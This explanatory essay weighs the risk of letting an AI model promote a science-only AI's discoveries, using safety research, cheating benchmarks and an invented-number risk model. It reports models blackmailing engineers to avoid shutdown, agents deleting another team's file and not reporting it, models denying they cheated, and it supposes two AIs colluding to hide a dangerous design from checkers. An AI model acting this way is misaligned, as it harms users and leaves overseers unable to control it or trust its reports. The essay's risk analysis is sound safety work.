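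*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. It traces this largely to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations with a user. That training had worked well enough for models that mostly chatted, but the good behaviour didn't carry over to situations in which they could use software tools and act by themselves. An agency would be making a similar change if it started with a question-and-answer service and later let the assistant send its own emails.

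The team then tried several remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values cut it to about 3%. The most efficient method used conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. It worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the model trained this way also did best on a separate audit. Training on situations like those in the tests lowered misbehaviour on the tests without improving behaviour on separate audits, so an agency relying on the test score would overestimate the model's safety.

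One of their smaller findings is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This matters for the adoption role because organisations often rename the assistants they buy. If newer models have the same weakness, an agency that called its assistant "Clean Air Helper" might accidentally undo some of the developer's safety training.

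A released model had the same weakness. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from that training. This is compatible with the encouraging results, because an average improvement over 53 tests leaves room for failure in any particular setting, including the adoption role. The agency would have to test the assistant on letters and questions like the real ones, and keep those examples away from whoever trains it.

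### How current assistants behave

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

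Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, so the choice of supplier may matter more than what the agency writes in the job description. Some of Gray Swan's other tests are closer to the work of persuading people. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a rate of 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (tricks that steer users towards a choice).

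Even the better models cheat under some conditions. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported results from hacking tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, though newer models have since replaced both. When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

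These tests mostly involve software, and an assistant that would take a shortcut in a hacking exercise might still write an honest letter. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". For a job as modest as answering questions about air cleaners, the best current assistants probably behave well nearly all the time. But the agency can't tell from this how they would behave in the rare case where honesty would lose it a sale.

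### Relying on weakness

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

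Defenders of the adoption role often argue, similarly, that the science-only AI is the powerful system and the assistant is a much weaker one that handles the paperwork. If that is the main reason for calling the arrangement safe, it is safe only while the assistant stays weak.

A limit on the assistant's abilities may not last long. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The agency might sign a contract for an assistant with modest abilities and find, a year later, that the supplier has replaced the model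 with a far more capable one under the same name, with no change to the job description.

The risk of manipulation depends on the gap in ability between the assistant and the people who check its work, not between the assistant and the science-only AI. An assistant could be far worse at fluid dynamics than the system that designed the air cleaner and still be much better than an official at predicting what a school board will overlook. The risk of hidden misbehaviour depends on whether the assistant can act without anyone noticing, which is why Anthropic's risk report begins by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

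The agency also can't solve the problem by choosing a weak assistant. AISI found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, according to CyberScoop, so a weaker model isn't necessarily more honest. It can do less damage when it misbehaves, but it would also be worse at understanding the engineers' record and more likely to mislead a board by mistake.

The defence is more durable if it relies on restricting the assistant's access and completing an audit before it starts work, because neither measure depends on the assistant having limited capabilities. Both measures get harder to maintain as the assistant gets better at influencing the officials around it, but the agency can at least check whether they are in place.

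### A job description for the air-cleaner project

An agency that took all this seriously might write the following terms for its assistant:

1. The assistant drafts letters to school boards and answers their questions about one tested air cleaner. It doesn't suggest changes to the design.
2. It uses only the facts in the engineers' signed record, and every letter includes the record.
3. It can't send anything. An official reads and sends each letter and each answer.
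4. It has no internet connection, no link to the science-only AI and no files on individual board members.
5. Each letter has at most 300 words, and the assistant writes again only if the board asks a question.
6. Nobody trains or rewards it according to how many boards buy.
7. It tells an official whenever it is unsure or has made a mistake.
8. Its permission ends after six months, or as soon as the supplier changes the model.

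The ban on design suggestions could fail through a helpful answer. Suppose a board complains about noise, and the assistant replies that a larger fan running more slowly would be quieter. If the official puts that idea in the next specification, the assistant has influenced the design without breaking into anything. The agency could require an engineer to find a physical reason for every change, whatever its source.

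Only an instruction restricts the assistant to the record. The assistant learned about air cleaners during training and can't put that knowledge aside on request. If a user asks about a room with high ceilings, it may give a plausible figure that no engineer measured. Software could block any number that doesn't appear in the record, but it would miss a vague assurance that the unit "copes well with larger rooms".

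The official who sends the letters may stop reading them. At ten minutes each, one person can check about 40 letters a day, so letters to 1,000 boards would take 25 working days. A manager who wants to finish in a week will be tempted to cut the ten minutes to two. The agency could set its software to release at most 40 letters per official per day, which would protect the reading time but slow the mailing.

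A technician could accidentally break the isolation by connecting the assistant to a shared drive that contains the science-only AI's files or the agency's notes on board members. Before work starts and after every software update, someone outside the project should try to reach the forbidden systems from the assistant's account, since asking the assistant whether it has access would prove little.

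The word limit fails if a board asks many questions. Ten 300-word answers add up to 3,000 words, more than enough to make a thorough persuasive case, and the boards that ask the most questions would receive the most persuasion. A cap on the whole exchange would prevent this but might leave a sensible question unanswered. Instead, an official could take over after the third question.

Even if the agency keeps adoption rates out of training, it can still select for persuasion when it chooses a supplier. If it tries assistants from three suppliers and renews the contract of the one whose letters win the most votes, it selects for persuasion just as surely as if it had trained the assistant to persuade. To avoid this, the officials who choose the supplier would need to see how accurate the letters were without seeing how many boards voted yes.

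The assistant can report its own mistakes only if it recognises them, and AISI's results suggest that models often don't. It won't report an unfair answer that it judged to be fair. The agency could pick one answer in twenty at random and have an engineer check it against the record, whether or not the assistant had flagged it.

The expiry date may become a formality, because after six months the officials will be used to the assistant, the waiting list of boards will be long, and renewal will take one signature. The officials could make renewal depend on a new set of awkward questions, written by someone who would be content to see the project go back to human staff. The supplier may also change the model unannounced, so the contract should require it to give notice and keep the old version running until the agency has tested the new one.

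## How much of the safety benefit is lost, and compared with what

Even an assistant that kept to all of these terms would add some risk, if only because it could influence the officials who read its drafts. Whether that risk undoes the benefit of the restriction depends on what the agency would have done instead.

### Three baselines

Risk analysts call the alternative a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference from a baseline. Absolute risk is usually harder to estimate, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. But marginal risk depends on which baseline is chosen, so the same AI model can look safe compared with a competitor's model and dangerous compared with the technology of 2023.

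The agency could compare the combined system with a single general AI, with the human-staffed arrangement, or with the current situation, in which people use AI assistants whatever the agency decides. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI alone claimed more than a billion users. Some school board members have probably already asked ChatGPT about air cleaners.

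Comparing the combined system with a single general AI is useful only if someone would use a general AI for engineering. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on a few tasks. If they are right, people will choose specialised systems because they perform better, and comparing the combined system with a general AI makes it look better than it should. So far the evidence points the other way, at least in mathematics, where general models have produced the strongest results. An agency that wanted the best available design in late 2026 would probably ask a general model, so a single general AI is a realistic baseline.

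### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation, using only invented numbers, can show how the answer depends on the baseline. "Harm" here means a disaster of the kind the restriction is meant to prevent, at any point in a long programme that produces many discoveries, since one air cleaner could hardly cause such a disaster.

The single general AI has a chance *g* = 0.05 of having harmful aims, and the model assumes that harm follows if it does. In the combined system, either AI could have harmful aims. The chance is *a* = 0.05 for the assistant and *s* = 0.05 for the science-only AI. An assistant with harmful aims has a chance *u* = 0.2 of turning the science to harm by itself. A science-only AI with harmful aims has a chance *c* = 0.1 of getting the assistant to serve them, for instance by producing a dangerous design that the assistant promotes in good faith. The risk from the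 combined system is then

*a* × *u* + *s* × *c* = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.015.

In the model, the human-staffed arrangement has a risk of 0.001. That would be the risk if a science-only AI with harmful aims could achieve them through unwitting officials one time in fifty.

The restriction with human staff therefore lowers the risk by 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049, and using the assistant raises it again by 0.015 − 0.001 = 0.014. The share of the benefit lost is

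(0.015 − 0.001) / (0.05 − 0.001) = 0.014 / 0.049 ≈ 29%.

On these numbers, the combined system keeps about 71% of the safety benefit, but it is also 15 times as risky as the human-staffed arrangement. Giving only one of these figures would be misleading.

Premise 4 of the objection is that the division of abilities makes no difference, which in this model means that *u* = 1. An assistant with harmful aims could then always use the science to do harm, just as a single AI could. The risk would rise to 0.055 and about 110% of the benefit would be lost, so the objection would succeed. The combined system would be slightly riskier than the single general AI because the aims of two systems can go wrong instead of one.

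### Which inputs matter most

The table changes the inputs a few at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Risk from the combined system | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 29% |
| *u* falls to 0.05 | 0.75% | 13% |
| *u* rises to 0.5 | 3.0% | 59% |
| *c* rises to 0.5 | 3.5% | 69% |
| *a* falls to 0.01 | 0.7% | 12% |
| *a* rises to 0.1 | 2.5% | 49% |
| *g*, *a* and *s* all rise to 0.1 | 3.0% | 29% |

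As the last row shows, the general level of danger hardly affects the share of the benefit lost. Two people who disagree about how likely AI systems are to have harmful aims could still agree that the assistant gives up 29% of the benefit. They would disagree about whether that loss is acceptable, because the extra risk is 1.4 percentage points in one case and 2.9 in the other.

The share depends much more on *u* and *c*. If all three systems are equally likely to have harmful aims, the combined system is safer than the single general AI when *u* + *c* is less than 1. The agency can also influence these two inputs more than the others, by auditing designs before the assistant sees them and by controlling what passes between the two AIs. Spera's theorem doesn't help estimate *u*, because it leaves out likelihood.

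The agency has less influence over *a*. It can choose a supplier, but published tests mostly measure behaviour such as cheating on software tasks, and cheating in 1% of runs doesn't imply a 1% chance that the assistant wants a disaster. The inputs can also change. If the supplier replaces the assistant with a much more capable one, *u* will probably rise even if the new assistant's aims are no worse. At *u* = 0.9, the combined system is no safer than the single AI.

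The combined system may look better than it should because the model assumes that people stop an assistant with harmful aims four times out of five but never stop the single general AI. Anyone who trusts human checks in the combined system should also trust them at least a little with the general AI. If people could stop that AI half the time, its risk would be 0.025, and the share of the benefit lost would be 0.014 / 0.024, or about 58%.

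### A flaw in both systems

The calculation so far treats the two AIs separately. If their aims are independent, the chance that both have harmful aims is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. But a single training mistake could affect both, especially if the same company builds them from the same base model. In the extreme case, whenever one has harmful aims the other does too, and the chance that both do is 1 in 20.

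A shared flaw doesn't raise the risk by itself. If the two AIs never help each other, the risk falls slightly, from about 0.015 to 0.014, because some of the harm one would have caused happens anyway through the other. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* similarly argues that a second rogue AI makes no difference if either one would have killed everyone.

The danger is that two AIs with the same harmful aims would cooperate. The science-only AI could hide something in a design, and the assistant could steer people away from looking for it. Let *q* be the chance that both have harmful aims, and suppose that they then succeed 80% of the time. The risk becomes

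(*a* − *q*) × *u* + (*s* − *q*) × *c* + 0.8 × *q*.

| How often both have harmful aims | Risk from the combined system | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 400 (independent) | 1.6% | 31% |
| Once in 40 | 2.8% | 54% |
| Once in 20 (always together) | 4.0% | 80% |

A fully shared flaw therefore destroys most of the benefit even though *u* and *c* haven't changed.

Current models share many weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of this correlation may exist because the models had seen some of the answers in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers several hundred models, found that two models often gave the same wrong answer. This was more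 common when they shared a developer or architecture, or when both were more accurate, so better models may not solve the problem.

These studies measured mistakes, and a shared mistake about an election is very different from a shared wish to do harm. Hubinger discusses aims in his post *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*, where he expects the alignment of the first advanced AI to be highly correlated with that of later ones. But he was writing about AI systems in general, not about a pair deliberately built to differ. A science-only AI that learned from proofs and measurements would have much less in common with an assistant than two chatbots have with each other. It would lose most of that advantage if developers made it by distilling the assistant or by trimming a general model from the same family.

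### The argument from existing use

Defenders of the assistant can argue that letting it write to a thousand school boards adds almost no risk, because an assistant with harmful aims can already influence hundreds of millions of people.

AI companies have used similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six had safety policies that referred to the risk from their models relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that the added risk would be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar provision but required the company to stay more protective than the other developer.

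The argument has some force. If an agency refuses to use an assistant, people will still use assistants elsewhere, and may even use them in the agency's own project. An official with 40 letters to write can paste the engineers' record into a chatbot at home. The project would then officially be staffed only by humans, but an assistant would be working on it under none of the limits in the agency's job description. Giving an assistant a formal role, with an audit, could be safer.

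But existing use can excuse only part of the risk. Suppose that an assistant with harmful aims has a chance *u*₀ of causing comparable harm without the project. The project then adds

*a* × (*u* − *u*₀) + *s* × *c*.

If *u*₀ is 0.05, the added risk is 0.0125, which is not much less than 0.015. Even if *u*₀ equals *u*, an added risk of 0.005 remains. This remaining risk comes from the science-only AI using the assistant, and no science-only AI is in use yet.

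There is also good reason to think that *u* is larger than *u*₀. An assistant in ordinary use mostly offers advice that people can get elsewhere. In the adoption role, it would stand between the public and a stream of powerful new technology. It would learn about each discovery before almost anyone else, and a minister who wanted the next discovery would be reluctant to challenge the programme that supplied it.

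The assistant would also get credit for the results. After 20 products that worked as promised, a school board will read the next letter less carefully. But this record is weak evidence that the assistant is honest, because an assistant with harmful aims would also have every reason to behave well for the first 20 products. The agency can reduce the credit the assistant gets by sending every letter in the name of the engineers who tested the product, and by changing supplier from time to time.

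General assistants are starting to gain this kind of leverage without a science-only AI, because the models behind them can already do original research, most visibly in mathematics. As that continues, *u*₀ will rise towards *u*, and the project will add less risk of its own. This is not reassuring, because the added risk falls only as the world without the project becomes more like the case of the single general AI.

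Existing use is a moving baseline. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December. An agency that compares its decision with what is normal at the time can accept a little more risk each year without taking a step that looks large. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model can look safe on this basis while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten agencies each added an independent 1.25% risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them would cause one would be about 12%.

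A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs* uses an invented example to show how badly small increases in risk can mislead. Each of several companies has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe. With two companies, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third company raises it by 2.9 percentage points, so that company could truthfully call its contribution small.

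A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, notes that fixed historical standards are clear and consistent but could handicap a developer, depending on what others do. The agency could use both baselines, comparing its plan with present conditions to see what its own decision changes, and with a fixed year, such as 2023, to see how much the total risk has changed.

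### Human experts with narrow tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in detail for leaving people in charge. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to prevent anyone from building a system that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three. Caps on computing power and strict legal liability would help enforce this. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but stays under human control.

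Aguirre thinks people would give up surprisingly little. Better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, he argues, because human physicists would make good use of better tools. He admits in the chapter *Engineering the future* that cures would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". He accepts it because almost everyone would still get the benefits later even if people waited too long, whereas people who rush and lose control may never get another chance.

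This supports the human-staffed arrangement less directly than it seems to, because Aguirre's proposal doesn't exclude AI from dealing with people. He would allow composite systems of several limited parts working together under human supervision, and he hopes AI will help with problems where no group can risk moving first, which is what holds up the air cleaner. But he lists personalised persuasion and manipulation among the serious threats from tools. His framework might therefore allow an assistant that helps manufacturers and school boards reach a deal, but give more reason for suspicion of one that writes persuasive letters.

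He judged tools to be probably manageable as long as they stayed about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. The assistants of late 2026 are far more capable, so an agency can't assume that his judgement covers them.

Human advocates also mislead people. Bengio and colleagues, who want AI to serve as a tool for human scientists, point out that people deceive others to advance their own interests. A sales representative on commission may exaggerate the life of a filter, and an official whose promotion depends on the project may leave out a bad test result. Aguirre himself describes present governments as slow and often captured by special interests. A well-supervised assistant could engage in less everyday exaggeration than the people it replaces. The agency could test this by having engineers check 100 letters from the assistant and 100 from people against the test record.

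A dishonest official is unlikely to cause a large disaster, because one official usually reaches only a few boards, works among colleagues who may object, and can lose a job or go to prison. These limits are the main justification for the model's low figure of 0.001. But that figure may be too low, because a group of people who controlled a stream of powerful technology could also do enormous harm on purpose, without an assistant's help.

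If the human-staffed risk were 0.01 and the assistant replaced the people responsible for it, the share of the benefit lost would fall from 29% to (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.01), or 12.5%. If the same people stayed in charge under all three arrangements, the risk they pose would cancel out of the comparison, leaving the share at about 30%. The second case seems more realistic, because an assistant that drafts letters doesn't replace the people who decide what the technology is for. Human dishonesty is therefore only a weak reason to prefer the assistant, though it is a good reason to supervise officials.

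### The cost of slower adoption

A comparison of risks leaves out what people lose while they wait. Hubinger calls doing nothing and adopting an unsafe proposal "equally unacceptable", and a slow rollout is a partial version of doing nothing.

Suppose the air cleaners would go into 10,000 classrooms of 25 children and prevent one missed school day per child each year. Full adoption would then save 250,000 school days a year. If adoption spreads evenly over one year with an assistant, the average classroom waits six months. If it takes three years with officials alone, the average wait is 18 months. Children would miss 250,000 more school days because of the extra year's wait.

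Delaying new medicines loses lives. Suppose the whole programme of discoveries would save a million lives a year, and relying on officials instead of the assistant delays it by one year. Using the assistant adds 0.014 to the risk of a disaster, so the expected deaths from using it and from waiting are equal if the disaster would kill 1,000,000 / 0.014 people, or about 71 million. Using the assistant saves lives on average only if the disaster would kill fewer people than that.

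Human extinction would be a much larger loss. With eight billion people alive, an extra risk of 0.014 means an expected loss of 112 million lives, so on these numbers people should be willing to wait more than a century. If the extra risk were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, and even a one-year delay would mean more deaths than that. The decision depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of 100. Aguirre's argument for waiting is persuasive when the possible disaster is permanent and not too improbable, but much weaker when a project's worst likely result is a few hundred air cleaners that work poorly.

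The assistant may also save less time than its supporters expect. It can write a letter in seconds, but it can't make a clinical trial finish sooner or get a school board to meet earlier. If letters and answers take three months of a three-year project, writing them instantly saves at most three months. An assistant that broke a deadlock between manufacturers and standards bodies could save years, so how much time is lost without one depends on which part of the deployment work is causing the delay.

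Delay can add to the risk too. If the human-staffed arrangement is so slow that people lose patience, they may give the whole job to a single general AI. Let *p* be the chance of this. The risk from choosing the human-staffed arrangement is then

*p* × 0.05 + (1 − *p*) × 0.001,

which is greater than 0.015 when *p* is more than about 29%. This is the same figure as the share of the benefit lost, because both come from 0.014 / 0.049. An agency that sees a one-in-three chance of its successors abandoning the human-staffed arrangement should therefore prefer the combined system, if it expects them to keep to that. They might not. People impatient enough to abandon their officials would also be tempted to drop the limit on letters and connect the assistant directly to the science-only AI, and *u* and *c* would then rise.
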